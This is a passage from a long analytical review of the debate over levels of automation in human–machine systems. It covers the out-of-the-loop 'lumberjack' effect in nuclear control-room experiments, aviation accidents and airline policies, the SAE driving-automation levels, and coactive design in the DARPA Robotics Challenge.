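Wickens and colleagues doubted that eight crews were enough to detect an effect. If they were too few, the study's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. As a rough guide, comparing two conditions across eight crews gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. Smaller differences could still matter in a control room, and the experiment would probably have missed them.

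*The Harder They Fall?* replies to this objection. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance. They added equivalent data from two more test scenarios, which raised the reported power to 0.94. The effects remained far from significant, with p = 0.78 for response time and p = 0.70 for task performance. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out with some irritation that Endsley ignored this reanalysis when she repeated the complaint about sample size in 2024.

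The reanalysis makes a large effect less likely, but an analysis with 94% power to detect a large effect can still have little power to detect a modest one. If the extra data came from the same crews, they would also make the estimates for those crews more accurate, but they wouldn't show how other crews behave.

Loft proposed Bayesian statistics as a better way to interpret such results. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the data were ten times as likely if automation made no difference as under the rival hypothesis. An ordinary p-value of 0.78 does not measure support for the absence of an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the answer would depend on subjective starting assumptions. The Bayes factor would depend partly on the effect size assumed under the rival hypothesis, but researchers could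 report it for several sizes to show whether the conclusion changes. Loft suggested doing this for the existing experiments with experts, which would take very little effort.

Endsley also objected that crews met a stuck valve in every scenario, so it would hardly have surprised them after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that they had randomised the order of conditions, and that crews had not simply learned the solution. Some found the block valve, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem.

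Randomisation stops one degree of automation from systematically benefiting from practice, but it can't make a familiar fault surprising. According to Loft, people often miss an automated system's first failure and get better at detecting later ones. Only one of each crew's four scenarios could have come as a surprise, so only about two crews could have been surprised at each degree of automation. Even in that scenario, the opening phase had shown the crew the fault before it became dangerous. The experiment therefore mainly tested how crews manage a known fault while other things go wrong, and it offers little evidence on whether automation makes people slower to notice the first sign of trouble.

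Endsley suggested two other reasons why the effect might not have appeared. Working through a checklist may keep people more involved than continuous control does, and the display may have made the automation's actions unusually clear. She also claimed that the crews had no competing tasks, but Jamieson and Skraaning, who knew the experiment better, described operators watching for deviations while diagnosing several problems at once.

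### No measure of routine work

Wickens and colleagues also objected that a study can't test a trade-off between routine work and failures if it doesn't measure routine performance. This is true of the trade-off as a whole, but the meta-analysis tested each of the effect's predictions separately, and two of its 18 experiments also had no result for routine performance. It would be odd to include those two and reject this study for the same gap.

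Without a measure of routine performance, the lack of an effect on failures is harder to interpret. If the higher degrees of automation barely helped crews in normal work, they may not have taken over much of it, and there would be less reason to expect trouble when a fault appeared. The French experiment did measure routine performance and found a benefit. Its participants performed no worse after failures, but there were so few of them that this proves little.

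### How often must the tree fall hard?

Part of the dispute is about how much weight a contrary result should carry. Endsley wrote that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, meaning that more automation raises the chance of out-of-the-loop problems but doesn't cause them every time. On this view, the size of the risk depends on factors such as competing tasks, training and display clarity, and a few studies that fail to find the effect would be unsurprising. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model makes universal predictions about what happens as automation increases. They said its defenders could either show that the predictions hold in realistic settings or change the model.

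Endsley is right that a tendency can have exceptions. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. But a probabilistic effect should still appear as an average difference when researchers compare enough crews, so they can test for it in control rooms if the tests are large.

Her explanation of situation awareness is harder to test. Endsley argued that high automation can free people's attention and raise awareness at first, but that this benefit disappears when other tasks compete for attention. A rise in awareness in the nuclear experiment would then be only weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. Her explanation may be correct, and it accounts for the minority of earlier studies that found higher awareness with more automation. But if both a rise and a fall count as consistent with the effect, researchers have to state in advance which one they expect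 in a given control room, and designers need to know this before relying on the prediction.

The evidence best supports Jamieson and Skraaning's modest claim that experiments in realistic settings have so far shown no reliable pattern. The evidence is much weaker for their suspicion that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Wickens and colleagues considered the question of complex work open and encouraged others to help study it.

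### Twenty-six aircraft accidents and incidents

Endsley's other evidence about professionals came from real flights. She sorted 26 automation-related accidents and incidents that Gawron had documented into groups by the problems involved, and some cases belonged to more than one group. She judged that 58% involved a loss of situation awareness or being out of the loop, 27% involved confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36% involved difficulty in directing it. Complex automation that did not behave as expected contributed to 61%.

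Such cases show that trained crews, not just students in a laboratory, can lose track of what the automation is doing, sometimes fatally. A list compiled by MITRE, a US research organisation, includes an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew was preoccupied with an apparent fault in the landing gear when a light push on the control wheel disconnected the setting that held their altitude. They did not hear the altitude alert.

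But the list includes only flights on which something went wrong and automation was involved, so it leaves out failures that crews caught and accidents on less automated flights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that highly automated aircraft have 1,000 failures and 15 end in accidents, while less automated aircraft have 200 failures and 5 end in accidents. The highly automated aircraft have three times as many accidents, even though each of their failures is less likely to end in one (1.5% against 2.5%). To test the lumberjack effect, researchers would need all four numbers, and a count of accidents gives at most two.

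Also, not all of the accidents involved a high degree of automation. MITRE's list includes a Delta jet that landed short of the runway in fog at Boston in 1973, while the crew were preoccupied with doubtful information from the flight director. A flight director shows the pilot how to steer but doesn't steer the plane, so it ranks low on most scales. Accident records are more useful for learning how automation fails than for showing that more automation makes failures worse.

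### More realistic failures

Both sides have reasons to want experiments with more realistic failures. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies and classified 93 automation failures using Jamieson and Skraaning's categories. Of these, 82 involved the car entering an unexpected or hidden mode, and 22 involved takeovers that a fault in the automation could have caused (some fitted both descriptions). Only two were systemic failures like the stuck valve.

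This supports Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that experimenters use too few kinds of failure, but it contradicts their impression that nearly all these failures are sudden, unexplained losses of function. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma had already argued that most research on takeovers bears little resemblance to real automated driving.

Wang and He (2026) studied silent failures, which are harder to notice because the automated car keeps driving on incorrect information about the road without alerting the driver to take over. Such a failure is more like a conflict program missing a pair of aircraft than a procedure stopping at a stuck valve. But drivers are seldom trained or licensed to supervise automation as nuclear crews are, so results from cars cannot show whether the pattern holds for professionals.

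Loft added that experimenters usually make automation fail at random. In aviation and defence, he had seen automation work well in some circumstances and badly in others, and experienced people learn which were which. A controller may know that a conflict-detection program is less reliable when aircraft are turning, and watch those aircraft more closely. Random failures remove this advantage, so laboratory studies could exaggerate the harm that automation does to experts. They could also understate it, because automation fails far more often in most experiments than in a modern control room, and people who expect failures watch for them.

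Professionals still worry about automation. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a large survey in which one seafarer complained that crews were becoming lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. This resembles the complacency that Endsley and Wickens describe. Like the nuclear operators' ratings, however, the complaint is testimony and does not show how performance changes with the degree of automation.

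### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would give each professional crew one unexpected failure after a long period of working automation. Crews would use the same display and differ only in how much the automation did. The researchers would measure routine performance first and then, shortly before the failure, ask the crews about the current state of the plant or traffic. The automation would stop for some crews and keep running incorrectly for others, since these failures probably make different demands.

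The main obstacle is recruiting enough crews. Because each crew can be surprised only once, researchers would have to compare separate groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, they would need about 26 crews in each group. With two degrees of automation and crews of three, that means about 156 licensed operators for a single kind of failure. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require about 64 crews in each group, or 384 operators. No single laboratory could easily recruit so many, but several plants could each add one surprise failure to the simulator training their crews already do.

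The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on the smallest difference that matters. For air traffic controllers, this might be the delay that uses up the usual safety margin between two aircraft. If controllers with the more automated program took longer than that to catch a missed conflict, Jamieson and Skraaning would have to accept that the lumberjack effect occurs in at least one kind of complex work. If the study ruled out a delay that long, Wickens and Endsley would have to say where they still expect the effect, and why not in air traffic control.

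## How the scales have fared in cockpits, drilling and cars

Even a scale that is no use for predicting operators' performance could help an airline write clear rules or help drivers understand what they are responsible for. Airlines, drilling engineers and the car industry have all tried using levels in practice, with mixed results.

### Airlines that wrote levels into their rules

A joint working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration and industry published the fullest account from aviation, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, in 2013. According to NBAA (2014), the business aviation association, the group had 34 members and drew on accidents, incidents, normal flights, and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations.

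The FAA group found that several airlines had started with policies that defined levels of automation as a simple ladder. After training crews and flying with these definitions, several concluded that they had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

The difficulty arises with just three features: the autopilot, the flight director (which only shows the pilot how to steer) and the autothrottle. If a crew can switch each one on or off separately, there are eight combinations. A scale on which each level adds something to the level below can include at most four of them. For example, one crew may fly by hand with the autothrottle on, while another uses the autopilot and sets the power by hand. Neither crew has more automation than the other, so any ranking of the two is arbitrary.

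The features also have modes, which a level doesn't show. In October 2004 the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet climbed in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb even if the aircraft is losing speed. The jet reached 41,000 feet with critically little energy and crashed. Most scales would have given the autopilot the same level in a safer climb mode. The working group found that investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed.

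A ladder of automation levels can also make bad advice look obvious. Some airlines told pilots who were confused about the automation to switch it all off until they had sorted out the problem. The group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. It also worried that managing the automation could distract crews from the flight path. Kathy Abbott, an FAA specialist, took up that concern in *Managing Automation or Managing Aircraft Flight Path* (2015) and reminded airlines that flying involves more than using automated systems.

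This is good evidence that fixed levels made poor operating rules. It is weaker evidence that they made flying more dangerous, because the group relied mainly on interviews and did not compare crews' errors before and after the airlines changed their policies. The airlines were also using levels to tell pilots what to do, which Sheridan and Verplank's scale was not designed for.

### One workshop of drilling engineers

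The evidence from drilling is much thinner. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, where Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented the levels of automation proposed by Sheridan and Verplank and by Endsley and Kaber. A technical section on drilling automation had been reviewing such levels over its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone at the workshop was finding them useful, and nobody said yes. He told Jamieson that the section considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

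The account rests on one exchange at one workshop, retold by two critics of levels. The critics don't say how many people were in the room, what the group had tried to do with the levels, or where the attempt failed. People may also stay silent because they have no experience with an idea or don't want to defend it in public. Still, a specialist group that had spent several meetings on the scales had a fair chance to find a use for them. One anecdote can't show what drilling engineers in general think of the levels, but it is a reason to survey them.

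### The case for the SAE levels

The scale for cars is by far the most widely adopted, and its aims are narrower than those of the scales in the research literature. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists four: to clarify the driver's role, settle which systems a law or standard covers, provide a framework for technical requirements, and make communication quicker and clearer.

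The levels are quite precise in the first of these jobs. They apply to the feature in use rather than the whole car, so one car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4. Rating each feature separately avoids giving a vehicle one level for every situation, a mistake the Defense Science Board had criticised in military programmes. A feature's level specifies whether the person must supervise, be ready to take over, or do neither.

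The shared vocabulary has also lasted. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report that SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits the standard with first giving engineers common terms and later expanding to recognise people's roles in automated driving. An engineer in Germany and a lawyer in California can both say "Level 3" and mean the same arrangement without having to explain it.

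However, the level records what a person is supposed to do, which may differ from what the person is doing. Under the standard, someone who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. The level also reflects what the manufacturer intends to build. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even during road tests in which a driver has to supervise it constantly. Levels are most useful for showing who has to watch the road, but during these tests Level 4 wrongly implies that the driver doesn't have to.

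### Level 2 and the leftover tasks

Canellas and Haga wrote their critique of the car levels after Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga, who had studied automation in aviation and military operations, replied that such inattention was foreseeable.

Canellas and Haga went through the definition of Level 2 clause by clause. It requires the driver to supervise the system, judge when it is appropriate to use it, and take over immediately when necessary. They called this "leftover allocation" because engineers automate what they can and assume that the person will manage the rest. They compared the driver to someone who must be ready to finish a job without notice, and will take all the blame if it fails, while a teammate has the only copy of the instructions.

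This is a strong objection to the cars themselves, and it fits the pooled finding that drivers using Level 2 look away from the road more often. The definition of Level 2 requires the driver to supervise but does not require the car to check that they are doing so.

Canellas and Haga went further and described both the vehicle designs and the deaths as symptoms of the levels. They gave no evidence that Tesla or any other company designed its system to fit the definition. SAE's committee aimed to keep the standard consistent with current industry practice, so the cars may have influenced the scale more than it influenced them. Deleting Level 2 from the standard would not have changed what Huang's car could do. It is more plausible that a government's use of the levels made this division of work look acceptable, but showing that would require evidence about regulators' decisions.

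### Level 3 and the unanswered request

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, asked what happens if a Level 3 driver does not respond when the car signals them to take over. In his 2018 talk *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what, and for whom?"), he pointed out that a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres during a ten-second warning. In that time, a driver who has been reading has to understand the situation and take control.

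Inagaki presented an analysis that he had made with Sheridan. They used the old ten-level scale to generate several kinds of takeover request, and compared their expected value:

- The basic request, which they took from the 2016 edition of the SAE standard, gives the driver a fixed time to take over. The system then switches off, whether or not anyone is driving.
- A level 5 request keeps the system on until the driver has taken over. If the driver never does, the car continues towards a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside.
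- A level 6 request lets the driver refuse, in which case the car continues towards a safe state. If the driver does nothing, the system switches off.
- A "level 6.5" request tells the driver to take over at once, and the system switches off almost immediately.

Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit if they do, *b* the benefit if the car brings itself to safety, and *c* the harm from a moving car that nobody controls. The basic request has an expected value of *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and the level 5 request has an expected value of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The level 5 request is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive unless the driver is certain to take over in time. Inagaki and Sheridan ranked the level 5 request first, then level 6, then the basic request, with level 6.5 last. Inagaki concluded that Level 3, as SAE then defined it, was not a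 sensible goal.

The ranking depends more on assumptions than on data about drivers. One assumption is that drivers respond equally often to the first three kinds of request, but they may respond less often if they know the car will bring itself to safety. This would matter if people handled the situation better than the car. Even then, an uncontrolled car is so dangerous that the level 5 request would probably still rank first. The larger assumption is that the car can bring itself to safety at all. If it can't, the level 5 request offers no advantage.

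The 2021 edition of the standard partly addresses the objection. SAE International explains that a Level 3 car may have a backup strategy that stops it in its lane with its hazard lights on if the driver doesn't respond. But the definition doesn't require one, so two Level 3 cars can differ on a feature that could decide whether an inattentive driver survives. Kaber instead wanted to keep the Level 3 driver more involved.

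Inagaki also thought that the scale was missing a level, because a car that asks the driver for help but can cope without it seemed to fit neither Level 3 nor Level 4. The 2014 edition had put such a car at Level 4, but the 2016 edition changed the definition. Under the 2021 wording, the test is whether the car can reach a safe state by itself whenever it needs to, so a car that always can would seem to be Level 4 even if it asks the driver first. The gap therefore looks smaller than it did in 2018, though "Level 4" may have a different meaning in older documents.

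Monitoring the driver is a common remedy, but Inagaki saw a difficulty with it too. At Level 2, a camera can check whether drivers are looking at the road, but it can't detect whether their minds are elsewhere. At Level 3, drivers don't have to look at the road, so warning them when they look away makes little sense. If the automation switches off after repeated inattention, it hands control to a driver who hasn't been paying attention.

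### Emergency braking and "Level 2+"

The SAE levels cover only systems that drive continuously. They exclude automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that braking is part of driving, and wondered how well a scale that excludes emergency braking could guide design or regulation. SAE's reason is sound if the levels are meant to state who is driving. But a buyer who treats the level as a measure of safety would see no difference between a Level 0 car with excellent emergency braking and one with none.

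Even specialists have trouble with this boundary. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of driving taxonomies, treats lane keeping assistance as Level 1, while the SAE standard lists it as an example of a system outside the levels. This is probably because carmakers use similar names for systems that steer continuously and systems that only nudge the car back when it drifts. The standard's rule is clear, but people can't apply it without knowing how the product works.

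SAE also forbids fractional or qualified levels, but Kim and colleagues show suppliers advertising "L2+" systems. These typically let drivers take their hands off the wheel. They are still level 2 because the driver has to supervise, and the plus sign wrongly suggests that the car almost doesn't need a driver. But the label does reflect a real difference, since driving with hands off the wheel feels unlike ordinary lane centring, and some newer systems can also start a lane change themselves. The official levels don't distinguish these systems from other level 2 systems, so marketing departments use their own label.

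The standard describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are names and a higher one is not better. Few people read numbers from 0 to 5 that way. Božović (2026), for example, asked in the headline of *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* what it would take for the company's robotaxis to become Level 5. The standard itself encourages readers to see the levels as ordered, because its account of how it adapted an earlier German scale describes "a step-wise progression through the levels".

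A robotaxi service confined to one city could be safer and more useful than a Level 5 car that drives everywhere badly. Inagaki made a similar point in suggesting that SAE should perhaps have called the levels "modes". That name would imply less of a ranking, although people might still rank modes numbered from 0 to 5.

### What drivers understand

In a letter to SAE, the carmakers' trade group Auto Innovators (2022) described "persistent confusion" among consumers and policymakers about a distinction the levels are supposed to make clear, the one between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. The group said they were especially confused about what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

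In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed 292 people in July 2018 to test drivers' understanding of vehicle automation. Of these, 111 saw the SAE names and definitions, and 181 saw names and definitions that the researchers had written for consumers. For each type of automation, people chose which of four tasks they would have to perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They scored one point for each task they correctly selected or left blank.

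The average score was 2.77 out of 4. Random guessing would average 2, so people understood only a little. They did best near the ends of the scale, where either the driver or the car does nearly everything, and worse on the middle levels, where a misunderstanding about supervision is most dangerous.

Plainer names and definitions did not solve the problem. The researchers' best versions scored significantly higher than SAE's for two of the six types, significantly lower for two, and about the same for the other two. "Assisted Driving" worked better than SAE's "Driver Assistance", but "Conditional Self-Driving" scored only 1.62, well below SAE's "High Driving Automation" and below random guessing. The question may partly explain that low score. The definition described a car that drives itself only in certain conditions, such as on highways, and people may have ticked "steer" because they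 were thinking of the rest of the trip.

Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This would suit Level 2, where the driver is always driving, better than Level 3, where someone who is riding may have to start driving within seconds. Their sample also limits the result, because respondents were about 62 on average and the researchers recruited them through their own centres' websites and online notices. Because people saw each name with its definition, the survey can't show how they would interpret "Level 2" in an advertisement.

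Kim and colleagues cite a more alarming European survey, in which 92% of consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car was on sale there. That is a serious misunderstanding, but the figure does not show what caused it. Consumers could have got the idea from news reports, brand names or optimistic executives without ever having heard of the SAE levels.

### How regulators and standards bodies use the levels now

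The levels remained the standard reference in 2025 and 2026, despite the criticism. SAE International's own magazine called them "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021). But FAME's *SAE taxonomy of driving automation* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated transport, lists them as the "current consensus" and refers to the 2021 edition. A revision is likely. The catalogue entry for ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international equivalent of the SAE standard, marks it as due for revision, with a date of October 30, 2025.

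China has its own recommended national standard for grading driving automation. The industry ministry proposed it, and 11 carmakers and suppliers helped draft it, according to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026). National standards like this spread the practice of grading cars by level, but they could also give the same level number slightly different meanings in different countries.

Regulators seem to rely on the levels less when they write detailed rules. Kim and colleagues found that policymakers use them to explain automated driving to the public and to discuss regulation in general terms, then switch to specific features and requirements. United Nations vehicle rules, for instance, have a category called Driver Control Assistance Systems, which includes hands-off systems that manufacturers might sell as "Level 2+". Carmakers also use levels to set rough goals for a new model,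 then specify its features one by one.

These findings come mainly from one three-hour workshop with seven experts from four European countries, who also stood in for ordinary drivers. They plausibly describe how some professionals work, and they match the earlier observation that levels may not stay in use beyond the concept phase of a design. Kim and colleagues advised policymakers to be cautious about endorsing the current levels, but conceded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to produce.

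### Is the scale at fault, or the car?

A driver who trusts a Level 2 car too much may have misunderstood the SAE level, believed the brand name, or grown used to a system that nearly always works. Crash reports seldom separate these causes. Kim and colleagues found that owners' manuals for Level 2 systems from several makers, including Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan, used each company's product name instead of the SAE level. Many owners may therefore learn what their car does without seeing its level. Research cited in the same review found that drivers felt less responsible when a system's name contained "auto" than when it contained "assist", which is evidence of harm from brand names rather than from SAE levels.

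An experiment could separate the effects of the label and the car by varying each independently. Researchers would give similar drivers the same simulated car under different labels, and also vary the car, for example by adding a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. The invented results below show how to read such an experiment.

| Drivers who missed a hazard (invented) | Label: "You must watch the road" | Label: "Level 2+" |
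|---|---|---|
| Car without a driver camera | 20% | 26% |
| Car with a driver camera | 8% | 9% |

In this example, the label raises the share of missed hazards by six percentage points in the first car and one in the second, while the camera lowers it by 12 to 17. Most of the harm would come from the car itself, and the label would matter mainly when the car did nothing to keep the driver's attention. Critics of the scale would have a much stronger case if changing the label made a large difference and changing the car a small one. The experiment should run for weeks, because the label may matter most on the first day and experience with the car may matter more later.

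This would not detect harm that reaches drivers through engineers or officials. If the levels lead companies to build Level 3 systems because 3 looks like the next step after 2, people who have never heard of the levels could still be harmed. To test that, researchers would need records of design decisions. They could then check whether teams that set goals by level were more likely than teams that set goals by feature to add automation without studying the driver's remaining tasks.

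Aviation may already have the data for a similar comparison. Some airlines dropped levels of automation from their policies but kept flying the same kinds of aircraft. If their crews then made fewer mode errors than crews at airlines that kept the levels, the scale was probably contributing to those errors. The airlines would have to account for other changes made at the same time, especially in training, but many already collect the necessary observations on routine flights.

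## Whether the proposed alternatives serve designers better

A designer who gives up levels still has to decide what to automate. The most detailed alternative is coactive design, developed by Matthew Johnson and his colleagues, who wanted designers to study interdependence instead of levels. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from how the person and the machine will depend on each other, and lets that shape both the machine's abilities and the display. By contrast, engineers commonly decide what the machine will do and then build a display for whoever is left supervising it.

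Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency. A hard dependency exists when one party can't do the job alone, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. A soft dependency exists when one party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. They suspect that soft dependencies are often what separates great teams from good ones.

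Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog can avoid obstacles, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Automation also creates new dependencies, so Johnson and colleagues expect designers to repeat the analysis.

Coactive design asks three things of each party:

- **Observability:** the other party can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task.
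- **Predictability:** it acts regularly enough for the other party to plan around it.
- **Directability:** the other party can influence it, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

For the program that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts, this might mean that controllers can see which aircraft it is tracking, know how far ahead it checks, and tell it to ignore a pair they have already dealt with. The requirements also apply to the controllers. If the program can't detect that a controller has just ordered a turn, it will keep warning about a conflict that no longer exists. Johnson and colleagues want enough of each quality to support the chosen way of working, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

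Endsley's advice on displays partly overlaps with coactive design, but coactive design adds a procedure for working out which information a particular job requires.

### How to analyse interdependence

The designer first breaks the task into small parts and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each part requires. Next, the designer lists the ways the team could do each part, with each party in turn as the performer and the others as supporters. The designer then gives every party a colour for each requirement, and the colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

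| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Can supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The colours show where one party can fill a gap, where one can back up another, and where only one party can do the work. The designer can trace the routes the team could take through the task by following the parts in order. For each route worth supporting, the designer writes down who has to observe, predict or direct whom, and these become requirements for the display and for the machine's behaviour. The designer then builds something that meets them and checks whether it has disturbed any other part of the task.

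Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network that delayed signals by at least half a second. One task included walking up to a hose and picking it up. The analysis covered only the robot and its operator.

| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
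|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Can't | Can do it easily | A virtual hose that the operator drags into place to show the robot where the real one is |
| Carry out the footsteps | Can | Can't help with balance, because of the delay | A more reliable walking algorithm |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Ways for either to do it and for each to help the other |
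| Check the grasp | Can't | Can, with a suitable view | A three-dimensional scene that the operator can view from any angle |

The team put a lot of work into the robot's walking, because every route to the hose depended on it and nobody could do it for the robot. The team did less work on recognition, because the operator would always be better at it than any program they could write in time.

Like the Fitts list, the table compares abilities, but it does so for a particular robot and operator on a particular step. It can also show work that both parties do well or that neither does. Designers also have to update the ratings. For example, the operator could see the hose only after the team built a video display, so the operator's rating would have been different before then.

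### Planning the footsteps

The operator couldn't help the robot balance, but could help decide where it walked. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the final report from the Florida institute where Johnson's team worked, describes the interface. The software laid out footsteps in a straight line to a target and fitted them to a laser map of the ground. The operator could drag a ring at the end of the path to move the target or turn the robot, which also let it walk sideways or backwards. The colour of each footstep showed how dangerous it seemed.

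The interface meets all three requirements. The map and the colours let the operator observe what the robot has sensed and how it judges the ground, the footsteps make its next moves predictable, and the ring lets the operator direct it.

If the robot waits for the operator's approval before it walks, it is at level 5 on the 1978 scale and in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, and either label shows at a glance that the person has the final say. But a robot that displayed only a column of coordinates and an "approve" button would also be at level 5, and its operator would have little idea whether the next step was safe.

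The level of automation also changed with the terrain. The operator could let the robot walk mostly by itself on flat ground and get more involved on mud or debris without switching modes. A designer could record this as a series of levels, but could not tell from them how the operator knew when to step in.

### What the robot contests can show

The team came closest to testing coactive design against a simpler approach while preparing for the contest. It recorded the movements of a successful grasp and played them back as a script. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team made the script stop at each step and show what was coming. This wasn't enough, because an operator who saw a mistake could only abandon the script and write a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change a step,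 repeat it or skip it.

A designer using levels could have made the first correction by moving from about level 7 down to level 5. The second correction helped because it let the operator amend the computer's proposal. A designer would not have found it by using levels, because the computer still proposes and the person still approves, and the scale does not specify whether the operator can amend a proposal.

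In the five contest runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, and only half ran without the operator intervening. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. Johnson and colleagues give no failure rates for the two earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

In those runs, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% controlled the joints one at a time, and the team judged that it would have failed three of the five runs without them. A designer who kept only the usual way of dividing the work would have removed this backup.

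Johnson's team won the virtual contest, for which 26 teams had qualified, with 52 of 60 points. The runner-up scored 39. The winning robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, which fits the team's explanation that it won by recovering well from trouble. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reviews all three phases of the wider competition. The team came first or second in each phase. In the 2015 finals, it completed all eight tasks with a real robot and took second place.

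This is a strong record for a demanding job, and better evidence than most design methods have. But the contest compared whole teams, which also differed in their walking software, engineering talent and practice. IHMC's team had trained on courses it built, including one with steeper hills and another with a heavier hose. Johnson and colleagues did not compare coactive design with a design based on levels, and a team this skilled might have done well with either.

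Other people described the same success in older terms. The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that the second-placed team in the finals used a "sliding scale of autonomy", which sounds like levels of automation. It also quoted the leader of the third-placed team, from Carnegie Mellon, who said that the robot and the human each did what they were good at, which is close to the Fitts list. Contest results can't show which method is better if a good team's work can be described in the terms of any of them.

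Norton, Ober and colleagues, who were not part of the team, studied the finals more systematically in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). They watched the operators of 20 of the 23 teams and compared their control methods with their results on each part of the tasks. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors in views that the operator could change. Both findings agree with what Johnson's team had done. However, they are correlations among teams that differed in many ways, and a designer who uses levels could also aim for a balance of abilities.

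### Allocating work in nuclear plants

Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019), in *Function allocation considerations in the era of human autonomy teaming*, proposed a broader approach that treats interdependence as one part of the job. According to their abstract, most documented projects had relied on a single method. They recommended combining methods to cover four activities:

1. Analyse what the work demands.
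2. Explore different ways of dividing it between people and machines.
3. Examine how the people and machines will depend on each other, in routine conditions and when something unexpected happens.
4. Compare what each option gains and gives up.

*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) treats the fourth activity as the most important, interpreting Roth and colleagues to mean that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs among options. For example, a conflict program that proposes manoeuvres might save controllers time on a quiet day but leave them less ready for a storm. The designer's job is then to compare several such options before choosing one.

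US nuclear plants have started to use some of these methods, under pressure to cut operating costs partly by automating work that now takes many people. Kovesdi (2023), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*, matched existing methods to each of the four activities. For the second, he suggested a grid that sets the functions against the situations in which someone has to perform them. Unlike a single level of automation, a grid for air traffic control could show that the program detects conflicts in normal traffic but the controller detects them when the radar feed is unreliable.

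For the third activity, Kovesdi describes two completed projects. During a major safety-related upgrade at one plant, analysts drew decision ladders, diagrams that trace how information leads to each important decision. They used the ladders to set the standards operators would have to meet when performing critical actions by hand. Another group carried out a hazard analysis of a preventive maintenance programme, looking for unsafe interactions between parts of the system. The analysis produced requirements for software to manage maintenance information.

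These uses show that engineers can turn the methods into specific requirements on real projects, but not that the resulting plants are safer or easier to run than plants designed with levels of automation. Kovesdi leaves it to future industry projects to demonstrate the framework that combines the methods. His examples also don't directly support coactive design, because they use other techniques to study interdependence.

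In the *Journal of Aircraft*, Ernst, Militello and Roth describe a related method with six activities. They applied it to crew arrangements for a planned US Army attack aircraft, and included simulations and an analysis of interdependence. Like Kaber's plan to use different methods at different phases, it is based on the assumption that no single technique is enough.

The proposed alternatives still require the measurements used in research on levels. For trade-offs, Kovesdi recommends testing crews in a simulator and measuring workload, situation awareness, task performance and teamwork. The first three are the outcomes that Jamieson and Skraaning complained of seeing in every study of levels. The new methods may produce better options to test, but designers still have to find out how people perform with those options.

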